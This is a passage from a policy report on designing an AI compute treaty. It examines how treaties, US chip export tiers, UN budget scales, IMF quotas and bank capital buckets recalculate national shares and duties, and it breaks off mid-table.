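States have nevertheless agreed to some duties that can grow without fresh ratification. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. But under Article 2(9), the parties can use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers. They can vote on an adjustment only after trying and failing to reach consensus. In the 1987 text published by UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, an adjustment needed two thirds of the votes cast, from parties that together accounted for at least half of total consumption. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* replaced the consumption test with separate majorities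 among developing countries and among the other parties, so that neither group could impose an adjustment on the other.

An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds every party six months after the UN formally notifies them, and no state can opt out. For example, the parties agreed to adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and most took effect for every party on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996). UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, the first in 1990 and the latest in 2018.

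Shipping treaties rely on tacit acceptance, in which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object. Amendments to treaties of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, used to need acceptance from two thirds of the parties. IMO's *Conventions* reports that members adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea in six different years between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances. The members had to write a new convention in 1974 to include them. That convention uses tacit acceptance for most of its technical annexes, where an amendment can be blocked only by objections from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Amendments now usually take effect in 18 to 24 months. A government that objects in time is not bound by an amendment, even if too few others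 object to block it.

| Procedure | What can change | Who can block it | Can one state stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | Limits on chemicals already covered | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries | No |
| Montreal amendment for a new chemical | The chemicals covered | States that decline to ratify, if there are enough of them | Yes, by not ratifying |
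| Tacit acceptance under the 1974 safety convention | Most technical annexes | More than a third of parties, or parties with half of world tonnage | Yes, by objecting |
| Recalculated compute share | A state's tier or the size of its duty | Nobody, unless the treaty adds a vote | Only if the treaty allows it |

These examples show that states sometimes accept new duties without ratifying them, but they are weaker support for a formula that runs by itself. Under both treaties, governments debate a specific proposal and have a chance to stop it, whereas a recalculated share changes when the data change. The ozone and shipping changes also usually apply to a whole class of parties, so a government that votes for a stricter rule knows its competitors will face it too.

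Giving each state a right to object would make a formula easier to accept, but it would fail in the cases that matter most, because the state most likely to object to a higher tier is the one whose compute has just grown.

### A dispute over a charge on ships

Tacit acceptance became controversial when the IMO tried to use it for an expensive measure, the proposed Net-Zero Framework, which would limit greenhouse gas emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed the limit. Governments met in October 2025 to adopt the framework as an amendment to the main treaty on pollution from ships. *Washington Moves to Weaken IMO Climate Plan with Last-Minute Rule Change* (Wittels, 2025) reported that the United States proposed "explicit acceptance" during the meeting, which would require countries to opt in after the vote. In a submission quoted in Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap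 Net-Zero Framework after formal submission*, the US called the tacit procedure "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue". According to Lloyd's List, supporters of the framework replied that the IMO had used the procedure for more than fifty years.

The members never voted on which procedure to use. Instead, they voted 57 to 49 to adjourn the meeting for a year, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*. BIMCO, a shipowners' association that wants to keep tacit acceptance, explains in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that the choice mattered because the draft's fixed dates began soon after the 16 months needed for tacit acceptance. If governments had to opt in one by one, those dates could pass before the rules were in force. On 4 December 2026 the members put off adoption again and agreed to continue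 talks in 2027, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

The United States opposed the charge itself and would probably have used any procedural argument available, so the dispute is not a clean test of tacit acceptance. Another objection bears more directly on consent. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations thought mandatory payments fell outside the relevant annex, and that governments that had agreed to automatic updates of pollution rules had not agreed to a charge. A compute treaty could avoid that argument by stating at the outset which duties may grow, especially if they include payments.

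### The American constitutional problem

The United States would be essential to any compute treaty, and its courts may not enforce duties that arise after ratification. The leading case concerns methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adjusted it so that developed countries would stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005, except for "critical uses" to be agreed later. In 2004 they granted the United States 8,942 metric tons for such uses. Up to 7,659 tons could come from new production and imports, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. They also decided that each government should take its available stocks into account before authorising more.

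The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed the full 7,659 tons, although American stocks were apparently at least as large as the whole 2005 allocation. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued to make the agency follow the parties' decisions, but lost. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them.

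The court reasoned that if the decisions were law, Congress would either have given legislative power to an international body or allowed treaty amendments without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. To avoid ruling on whether the Constitution permits either, it read the protocol as creating a continuing political commitment. Similarly, the judges wrote, nobody would think American law had changed if the members of a treaty on saving fuel later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour.

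The ruling is fairly narrow. The protocol had left the conditions for critical uses to later meetings, which the court called an "agreement to agree". Both sides accepted that the disputed decisions were not adjustments, which Congress had treated differently. The Clean Air Act defines the protocol to include adjustments that the parties adopt, so Congress had accepted some later changes in advance. For methyl bromide, however, it told the EPA to follow the phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and go no further. Congress thus accepted the 1997 adjustment without committing itself to stricter ones.

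A compute formula might do better in court if the ratified text specified the data, the calculation and the resulting duties. The annual figures would then apply a rule the Senate had approved, instead of filling a gap in the treaty. If the parties could choose new weights or thresholds at each meeting, the treaty would look more like the methyl bromide exemption. The 2006 case did not settle how courts would treat either design. Under both, the government would probably need legislation to inspect AI chips, because private companies own most of those in the United States. Congress could also freeze the formula as of a particular date, as it did with methyl bromide.

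### Privileges, duties and entry into force for compute

The list of states that must ratify a treaty before it takes effect can be separate from the list of states with heavier duties. A compute treaty could take effect once the United States and China ratify it, and every party's duties could then be recalculated each year. Annex 2 is a reason to keep the list of required states very short. Each added state can delay the whole treaty, so a state belongs on the list only if the treaty would be useless without that state. Data on chips or data centres would be a poor way to choose these states, just as reactor tables were.

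The reasoning behind the nuclear cut-off applies to privileges that states could earn by installing chips. If every state with more than 3% of world compute had a veto, the imaginary state A would gain one by opening its gigawatt data centre. A government that wanted the veto might buy chips it did not otherwise need. A limit on permitted capacity that rose with a state's current share would be worse, because a state could earn the right to buy more chips by buying chips. It is safer to reserve such privileges for a closed list of states, provided that the qualifying date has passed before governments know it will matter. If negotiators announced in January that they would count chips in December, states would have most of a year to buy more.

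If the list were closed, a state whose industry developed late could still lose out permanently, because most AI chips have ordinary commercial uses. The nuclear treaty largely avoids this problem. Establishing how many chips a state had on a past date would also be harder than establishing whether it had exploded a bomb. The argument for closing the list does not cover privileges for states with little compute, such as access to shared regional chips, since no state qualifies for those by building up its compute.

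With duties, the incentive is reversed. A closed list would exempt every state that built data centres later, and companies could avoid the heavier rules by putting their next data centre in an unlisted country. The main argument for fixing duties is therefore that states should consent to them, and it is stronger for some duties than for others. Reporting chips to a register costs fairly little, and a government can foresee roughly what more frequent reports or inspections would involve. Payments can grow much faster. If each state paid a part of the treaty's budget equal to its compute share, state A's part would rise eighteenfold in three years, from 0.2% to 3.6%, and the budget itself might grow too. Its parliament could reasonably ask to vote on that increase. It would have less reason to demand a vote before inspectors could visit the new data centre, because ratification could delay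 the heavier inspections for years.

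## What happened when the United States sorted countries into compute tiers?

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many AI chips most of them could buy. The Trump administration abandoned it four months later. The framework is the closest thing so far to a trial of compute tiers, though an imperfect one. It was a national export rule, so it did not need other countries' consent. It also restricted a benefit, access to American chips, whereas a treaty tier based on compute would mostly impose duties.

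### How the tiers and caps worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, wanted to keep the means of training the most advanced models away from China and other adversaries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that advanced chips were increasingly reaching China through third countries. The bureau also wanted trusted buyers abroad to have enough chips for ordinary uses. It therefore required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, then relaxed the requirement for some destinations.

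The top tier contained the United States and 18 partners: ten EU members, Britain, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally import chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists Macau and 22 countries in the bottom tier, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. These are broadly the countries under American arms embargoes, and sales to them remained almost entirely banned. Every other country was in the middle tier, where the caps applied.

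The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 at 16-bit precision has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Dividing by this figure converts the caps in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an online copy of the rule's text, into H100-equivalents.

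| Limit in the middle tier | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One country whose government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | up to 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
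| The same company, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The country cap stayed the same for three years and did not count chips exported before 2025. A government could raise it to as much as double by promising the United States that it would protect the chips. The rule's list of countries that had made this promise was empty when the rule was published.

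The company caps mattered more than the country caps. A company in a middle-tier country could apply for approved status if it met strict security standards and its government had an arrangement with the United States. An approved company's chips did not count towards the country cap, and a country could have several approved companies. Three such companies could together have installed almost a million H100-equivalents by 2027.

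These caps rose on a preset timetable, by about 20,000 H100-equivalents a quarter until early 2026 and 50,000 a quarter after that. The bureau had estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would need, and it set the caps about 12 months behind that estimate. The increases therefore followed a forecast rather than new data, though officials planned to review the allocations for later years annually.

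Two other parts of the rule did adjust automatically. Companies based in the top tier could get a single approval to build data centres in most of the world if they kept no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside that tier and no more than 7% in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. These limits were recalculated shares applied to companies instead of states, so a company that expanded at home could also install more abroad. The other part was the control on exporting model weights, the trained numbers that make a model work. It exempted any model trained with fewer operations than needed to match the best openly published one, so the threshold would rise as open models improved.

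### Where six countries were placed, and who objected

India, Poland, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates were in the middle tier. The bureau described the top tier as countries whose governments had taken steps to stop advanced technology leaking to adversaries, and whose business environment would encourage firms to use AI in ways that served the security interests of the United States and its allies. It published no assessment of how each country had done on these criteria, so a government that thought it deserved a higher tier had no score to dispute.

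The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) said the 18 partners were chosen because they were allies that had explicitly aligned their China policies with Washington's. It predicted that the rule might have the opposite of its intended effect. Alignment explains Switzerland's exclusion fairly well, given its neutrality, but it explains Poland's less well, since Poland is a NATO member that buys much of its weaponry from the United States.

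Placing countries in the middle tier by default also gave India the same cap as Malta, although India has more than two thousand times as many people. MP-IDSA, an Indian defence think tank, complained in *Computational Resource Control* that the methods behind the allocations were unclear. Rhodium Group, an American research firm, criticised the rule in *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) for splitting the EU's internal market, since ten members were in the top tier and 17, including Poland, were not. The European Commission objected on similar grounds on the day the rule came out. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, also opposed the rule.

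The United States already had another list of trusted countries, with different members. India, Poland and Switzerland were all in Country Group A:5, whose members can receive many military and dual-use goods on easier terms. Although Washington could reasonably trust a country with thermal cameras but not with unlimited AI chips, a government reading both lists would have had trouble telling how far Washington trusted it.

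### The Gulf states after May 2025

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to begin complying with most of the Framework. By then the Trump administration had signalled that it would replace the rule with something simpler, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the Framework and would not enforce it in the meantime. One of its complaints was that the rule had demoted dozens of countries to second-tier status.

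The announcement coincided with President Trump's visit to the Gulf, where American and Gulf companies and governments signed several large AI agreements. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* traces the UAE's later gains to an AI partnership that the United States and the UAE agreed to during the visit.

The announcement meant that companies in India, Poland and Switzerland could again generally buy advanced chips without a licence, as they could before January 2025. It did less for the Gulf states. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar avoided the new caps but still needed licences, because in October 2023 the United States had extended its chip controls to Country Group D:4, a list of countries that raise concerns about missile technology, which included all three.

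| Buyers in | Before January 2025 | Under the Framework | From May 2025 | From July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Poland, Switzerland | No licence | Licence, with a country cap | No licence | No licence |
| Qatar, Saudi Arabia | Licence | Licence, with a country cap | Licence | Licence |
| UAE | Licence | Licence, with a country cap | Licence | No licence for named buyers |

The table leaves out subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that these subsidiaries still need a licence wherever they are.

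On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to two Gulf companies, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia. According to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish the requirements.

A GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, according to Nvidia's published speeds, so each approval covered roughly 88,000 H100-equivalents if Commerce was counting single processors. The figure is nearer 130,000 under the Framework's measure, which uses the precision that gives a chip its highest score, because GB300s are especially fast at 4 bits. On either figure, one company could buy far more than the Framework's default for a whole country. But the Framework would have let an approved company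 install 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and 170,000 by the middle of 2026, so the Gulf companies may have gained less from the repeal than the change of policy suggests. Under both administrations, these companies could get large numbers of chips only after their governments had reached an understanding with Washington and the companies had accepted security conditions.

The UAE's position changed again on 10 July 2026. The new rule, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), took the country off the missile list and a similar one for chemical and biological weapons, and moved it into Country Group A:5. Under the enforcement policy of May 2025, that move alone would have ended chip licensing for almost every buyer in the UAE. Commerce instead kept the requirement for the country as a whole and exempted certain buyers:

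- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again to keep the exemption.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

The rule doesn't limit how many chips these buyers may import. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary is supposed to decide within 30 days. So for AI chips, the UAE's promotion to a better country group matters less than which buyers are approved.

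The July rule made no such change for Saudi Arabia or Qatar. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that in November Qatar, the UAE and Israel signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The declaration proposes five working groups, including one on supply-chain cooperation, but it does not replace a chip licence.

American policy towards the bottom tier also changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, replacing a policy under which officials presumed they would refuse them to China. In November 2026 another rule tightened control over chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely.

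Pillsbury, a law firm, explained that Commerce had never completed the steps needed to repeal the Framework, so it remained legally in effect all this time. Exporters who relied on the announcement of non-enforcement faced some risk, because the government has five years to bring a case. On 12 May 2026 GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The July rule still treated the worldwide licence requirement as existing law that Commerce was choosing not to enforce in most places.

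### What the repeal says about fixed lists

The repeal is weak evidence that fixed lists go out of date. The country list was four months old, and hardly any country's compute could have changed enough in that time to make its tier look wrong. A new government disliked the policy and could drop it without other countries' agreement. The 18 partners lost their advantage over the middle tier, and the middle tier escaped its caps, but neither group had a vote.

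Under a treaty, a new American government could still withdraw, as the United States is doing from the climate convention, but it could not rewrite the list for the remaining parties. This would protect the list from sudden repeal but also make its mistakes harder to correct. The Framework provides no evidence of how governments would negotiate over such a list, because the countries on its list never had to agree to anything.

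The older country groups are more informative, because they stayed in force after the change of government. The United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024 but left it on the missile list for another 22 months. *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026), by Arnold & Porter, a law firm that advises exporters, says American rules treated a close security partner "like a serious diversion risk". A list can therefore lag behind policy even when a single government controls it. Still, how fixed a list is depends largely on who must agree to change it. Once Commerce decided to act, the UAE changed groups in a day, whereas Turkey needed years of negotiation to leave one annex of the climate convention.

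The Framework also did not test whether compute is a good basis for tiers, because the bureau did not use compute to assign countries to them. The United States and China have more AI computing power than any other country, and the rule put them at opposite ends. New Zealand, which has very little, was in the top tier. When Commerce promoted the UAE, it cited military ties, trade, investment and the country's export controls, not the number of chips there. That was sensible for a rule about smuggling, because the number of chips in a country does not show whether its government will stop companies from passing them on. A treaty that used compute shares to allocate inspections would have a different purpose, and it would probably put the United States and China in the same tier.

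The caps would also have slowed the growth of computing capacity in middle-tier countries, which might otherwise have made their placement look outdated, but treaty duties such as inspection need not stop a state from building more capacity.

The Framework's caps show better than its country list how quickly a number in a compute agreement might become impractical. Rhodium Group warned that the caps risked becoming obsolete. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes about 500,000 chips. If those are GB300s, the total is about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what one approved company could have installed in a country by 2027. An American company using the 7% rule would have needed about 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide before it could own that many in the UAE. Unless several companies had shared the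 site, each under its own cap, the first Gulf data centre of that size would have needed an exception or a new timetable.

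## How do existing institutions recalculate national shares?

The caps in the American chip rule rose on a preset timetable. Several international institutions use updated data instead. The United Nations recalculates what percentage of its budget each member should pay, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) recalculates how large each member's stake in the fund should be. Regulators score the world's largest banks every year. In the 1990s the ozone treaty sorted developing countries by how much of certain chemicals they used per person. Each of these calculations resembles calculating a compute share, but the institutions differ greatly in how they use the results.

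### The UN scale of assessments

Every three years the UN General Assembly adopts a scale of assessments, which sets the percentage of the UN's regular budget that each state must pay. According to the UN's *Committee on Contributions*, the scale for 2025–27 starts from each country's gross national income (what its residents earn at home and abroad), converted into dollars, normally at market exchange rates.

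A single year's income can be misleading, for instance if a currency has just collapsed. The UN therefore runs the calculation twice, once with income averaged over three years and once over six, and takes the mean of the two results. For the 2025–27 shares, it used income from 2020–22 and 2017–22.

Suppose a state has an average income of $490 billion, foreign debts of $80 billion and 80 million people. The calculation then goes as follows:

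1. **Debt.** The UN assumes that countries repay their foreign debt over about eight years, so it deducts an eighth of the debt from the income of any state below the World Bank's high-income line. That removes $10 billion here and leaves $480 billion, or $6,000 per person.
2. **Low income.** A state whose income per person is below the world average gets a discount equal to 80% of the shortfall. If the average is $12,000, this state is 50% below it and gets a discount of 40%, which reduces its counted income to $288 billion. States above the average make up the difference.
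3. **Limits.** The resolution of the UN General Assembly sets a minimum rate of 0.001%, a maximum of 0.01% for the least developed countries, and a maximum of 22% for everyone else. Other states cover whatever the two maximums remove.

The state in the example pays on about 59% of its income. The discount shrinks steadily as a state approaches the world average, but its payment jumps when it passes the average, because it then starts to pay for other countries' discounts.

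Only the United States benefits from the 22% ceiling, since it has about a quarter of world income. The ceiling was 25% until the end of 2000. The Assembly lowered it after the US Congress made paying off American arrears conditional on a cut. The income data did not require the cut, and other states had to pay more because of it.

### How far China's rate lagged

China is a good test of the method because its economy grew quickly. The table compares China's rate with its share of world output at market exchange rates, which is close to its share of world income.

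| Scale | China's rate | China's share of world output in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.995% | 4% |
| 2001–03 | about 1.5% | 4% |
| 2004–06 | 2.053% | 4% |
| 2007–09 | 2.667% | 6% |
| 2010–12 | 3.189% | 9% |
| 2013–15 | 5.148% | 12% |
| 2016–18 | 7.921% | 15% |
| 2019–21 | 12.005% | 16% |
| 2022–24 | 15.254% | 18% |
| 2025–27 | 20.004% | 17% |

The gap was widest in percentage points in 2015, the last year of the 2013–15 scale, when China produced nearly 15% of the world's output but paid 5% of the budget. The data behind that scale ended in 2010. China's share of world output averaged about 7.5% over the two base periods, so roughly three quarters of the gap came from old data. Most of the rest came from the discount for low income, which would have applied even with current data.

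By 2025 the gap had reversed, with China paying a larger share of the budget than its share of world income. Its income per person has reached roughly the world average, so it has lost nearly all of its discount. It also appears to have passed the average in at least one of the two base periods, because the extra amount China pays because of the American ceiling is too small to explain the excess by itself. China's rate rose by 31% between the last two scales, although its share of world output barely changed.

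A compute formula with discounts for poorer states could behave in the same way. A state's duties might stay well below its compute share for years and then overshoot it, and its government would find the sudden rise hard to explain at home. In the 2024 debate, according to the UN's summary, one delegate said it was "not fair" that his country's share had quadrupled in 15 years.

### Who decides the UN rates

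A committee of 18 experts does the preparatory work. The UN's *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) records the committee's review of the method for the current scale. The committee's recommendations are not binding. The scale takes effect when the General Assembly adopts it by a vote of two thirds of the states voting, as the UN Charter requires.

The Assembly usually adopts the scale by consensus, but at the end of 2024 Russia unexpectedly asked for a recorded vote in the budget committee. The UN reported that 151 states supported the scale, five opposed it and Togo abstained. No single state can veto the scale, even if its own rate is about to rise by a third.

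The experts can also recalculate the scale without changing what states owe. Their annual report included an updated scale in June 2025, six months after the current rates took effect (UN, 2025), but states kept paying the adopted rates. The committee has considered annual recalculation, but the Assembly has never introduced it. As a result, the rates that states pay in 2027 will be based on income data that end in 2022.

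The scale sets what each state owes, but the UN has few ways to enforce payment. A state loses its vote in the Assembly only when its arrears reach the amount due for the previous two years, and the United States has often paid late.

### IMF quotas

Each IMF member has a quota, which determines how much money it commits to the fund, how much it can normally borrow and most of its voting power. Most governments want a larger quota, even though they would have to commit more money.

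The IMF has a formula for what each member's share of the quotas should be. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, sets out its four variables:

- **GDP, 50%.** This is a blend of output at market exchange rates (60%) and output adjusted for local prices (40%).
- **Openness, 30%.** This adds up a country's payments and receipts for goods, services, income and transfers.
- **Variability, 15%.** This measures how much a country's receipts and capital flows fluctuate, as an indication of how likely it is to need a loan.
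- **Reserves, 5%.** These are a country's holdings of foreign currency and gold, averaged over 12 months.

Each variable enters as a share of the world total. The IMF adds up the weighted shares, raises the sum to the power of 0.95, and rescales the results so that they total 100%:

calculated share ∝ (0.50 GDP + 0.30 openness + 0.15 variability + 0.05 reserves)^0.95

The exponent compresses the differences between large and small members. If one country's weighted sum is 100 times another's, its calculated share is only about 79 times as large. A drafter could compress compute shares in the same way to keep the two largest powers from dominating a budget or a vote.

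IMF staff regularly update the calculated shares. The IMF's *Quota Formula*, for example, extended the data by a year, to 2013. It also simulated other versions of the formula, including some that dropped variability or used a stronger compression factor of 0.925. Staff have argued that variability is a poor guide to how much a country might need to borrow. Every variant would help some members and hurt others, so the update also gave governments more to disagree about.

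Recalculating IMF quota shares doesn't change the actual quotas. The IMF must review quotas at least every five years, but any change needs 85% of the total votes, and no member's quota can change without its consent. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, so it can block a change by itself. The arrangement is circular because current quotas determine most of the votes that members cast on whether to revise quotas.

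### How old the IMF's actual shares are

The last IMF review that substantially changed members' shares ended in 2010 and used data up to 2008. It took effect only in January 2016 because the US Congress did not approve it until December 2015. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) notes that the review was a major step towards recognising emerging economies, but that actual shares still differ substantially from the calculated ones.

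China has the largest gap between its actual share, about 6.4%, and the share the formula produces, roughly 14%. Japan's actual share is slightly larger than China's, although its economy is less than a quarter the size of China's.

The following review ended in early 2020 without any increase. At the next one, in December 2023, members agreed to raise every quota by half, which leaves their shares unchanged. They also asked the IMF's executive board to develop options for realigning shares, possibly with a new formula, by June 2025. In September 2026 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the BRICS group, which includes China and India, were still calling for reform, according to Sputnik's *金磚國家呼籲改革國際貨幣基金組織和世界銀行* (2026). The Russian state outlet blames the lack of reform on American reluctance to lose a veto. Its account is partisan, but the United States would lose its veto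 if its voting share fell below 15%.

The IMF's next review is due by December 2028. Until members agree to a realignment, voting power will continue to reflect a bargain based on data that are already 18 years old.

### The annual list of important banks

The closest working model for an annual compute share is a ranking of banks rather than states. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wanted the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide to hold more capital to absorb losses. Every November, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a group of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, publishes a list of these banks sorted into five buckets, with stricter requirements for higher buckets.

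The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* explains the scoring. The committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, uses 13 indicators in five categories:

| Category, each worth 20% | What the indicators cover |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, a broad measure of assets and commitments |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country |
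| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, and securities issued |
| Substitutability | Payments, custody of assets, underwriting and trading volume |
| Complexity | Derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale |

For each indicator, the committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of large banks and multiplies by 10,000, so a bank with 3% of the total scores 300. The committee then averages the indicators within each category, with somewhat different weights for substitutability, and averages the five category scores to get the overall score. It caps the substitutability score at 500 because that category had a larger effect than the committee intended on banks that dominate payments or custody.

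A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* gives the thresholds, which it fixed using data from the end of 2012:

| Bucket | Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% |

The thresholds stay the same, but the totals used to calculate the scores change every year. Total exposures in the sample were €66.3 trillion at the end of 2013 and €112.3 trillion at the end of 2024. The size score of a bank with €2 trillion in exposures at both dates would have fallen from 302 to 178. The imaginary state B leaves the upper compute tier for a similar reason. This result makes more sense for banks than for states, because a failing bank is easier to replace when the rest of the system has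 grown.

Another drawback of relative scores is that if one bank corrects its data, the total changes, and so does every other bank's score. The Basel Committee notes that such corrections have typically been too small to move a bank between buckets. A large correction to the compute figures for the United States or China, however, could move several smaller states across a threshold.

### The 2026 list and the delay before it binds

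The latest list came out on 25 November 2026. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports that it has 29 banks, the same number as the year before. Bucket 5 is empty, bucket 4 has only JP Morgan Chase, bucket 3 has five banks, bucket 2 has seven, and bucket 1 has 16. Only two banks changed buckets. BNP Paribas of France rose from bucket 2 to 3, and Mitsubishi UFJ of Japan fell from bucket 2 to 1.

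Under the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), a higher capital requirement applies from the January fourteen months after publication, while a lower one applies immediately unless national authorities delay it. BNP Paribas (2026) says that its new bucket is based on data for the end of 2025 and brings a 2% requirement from 1 January 2028, two years later. *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* (Walker, 2026) reports that Mitsubishi UFJ's requirement falls to 1%. That reduction could take effect less than a year after the end of 2025.

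The delay gives a bank time to raise capital or reduce its business. The move also matters less for BNP Paribas than the headline figure suggests, because French authorities impose a separate requirement on nationally important banks. That requirement reaches 2% on the same day, and only the higher of the two counts. The new bucket does affect a rule that limits borrowing relative to total exposures, and the bank expects its minimum under that rule to rise from 3.85% to 4.10% if nothing else changes.

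Supervisors can use their judgement to propose changing a bank's score, but under the rules such cases should be rare and well documented. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger argument to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it, and the reverse applies to foreign supervisors. This gives some protection against governments that favour their own banks or want to burden a competitor. The FSB and national authorities then make the final decisions in consultation with the Basel Committee.

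The committee reviews the method every three years. In October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) opened a consultation on the latest review and finished new rules against banks temporarily shrinking around the reporting date. The list isn't based on a treaty, so a bank's duty comes from national regulators, who have agreed in advance to follow the result. For most governments the cost is also indirect, because it falls on banks and their shareholders. A compute treaty would apply its formula to the governments themselves, so they would probably want more say over the outcome.

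### The ozone treaty's limit per person

Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol gives developing countries extra time to phase out the chemicals the protocol controls. Originally, a country qualified if the parties recognised it as a developing country and its annual consumption of the main chemicals, CFCs and halons, was below 0.3 kilograms per person. The protocol weights each chemical by how much it damages ozone. A country that met the limit when it joined, or at any time before 1 January 1999, could delay its cuts by ten years.

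Under the limit, a large country could consume a great deal in total and still qualify. China, with well over a billion people, could have consumed more than 300,000 tonnes a year. The limit for a country of two million was 600 tonnes a year, which a rich state with a hot climate and many air conditioners could easily exceed.

Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates did exceed it. In the early 1990s they counted as developing countries outside Article 5, as did Singapore and South Korea. Kuwait and the UAE were even billed for contributions to the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply. All four states later came under Article 5, as their consumption fell or better data became available. For a few years, new figures could change a state's timetable and its role in the fund without a treaty amendment.

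States reported their own consumption data. A developing country that had not yet reported could receive Article 5 status provisionally, and in 1994 the parties decided that it could lose that status if it still did not report. Without that rule, a country above the limit could have kept its status by not reporting. A compute treaty that relied on national declarations would need a similar rule.

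Article 5 has since become much closer to a fixed list. After 1998 no country could newly qualify through its consumption figures. The phase-out has also made the old test useless, because consumption of CFCs and halons is now almost zero everywhere and nearly every country would be under the limit. States that have left the group, such as Malta, Romania and Croatia, did so at their own request in connection with joining the European Union. Singapore, South Korea, Qatar and the UAE remain in it despite their wealth. So does Turkey, which the climate convention still lists in Annex I.

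When the parties extended the protocol in 2016 to HFCs, a family of greenhouse gases used in cooling, they kept the Article 5 group but split it by naming countries. Most members had to freeze their consumption in 2024. Ten countries, including all six Gulf monarchies, India and Pakistan, have until 2028. Negotiators had years of national data by then, but they still used a list to decide which countries got the later date.

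Measuring per person would matter for compute as well. India has more than a hundred times as many people as the UAE, so a per-person threshold would apply to the UAE long before it applied to India, even if India had far more chips. Such a threshold would be a poor guide to where inspectors should go, though it might be a reasonable guide to what a state can afford.

### When a new number changes a duty

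Recalculating a share shows what a rule would give on current data. If the new figure also has automatic effect, it changes a state's duties unless somebody acts to stop it. The UN and the IMF recalculate shares, but the new figures do not take effect automatically. The bank list comes close to combining recalculation with automatic effect, as did Article 5 while its consumption test was open.

| | UN scale | IMF quotas | Bank list | Article 5, until 1999 |
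|---|---|---|---|---|
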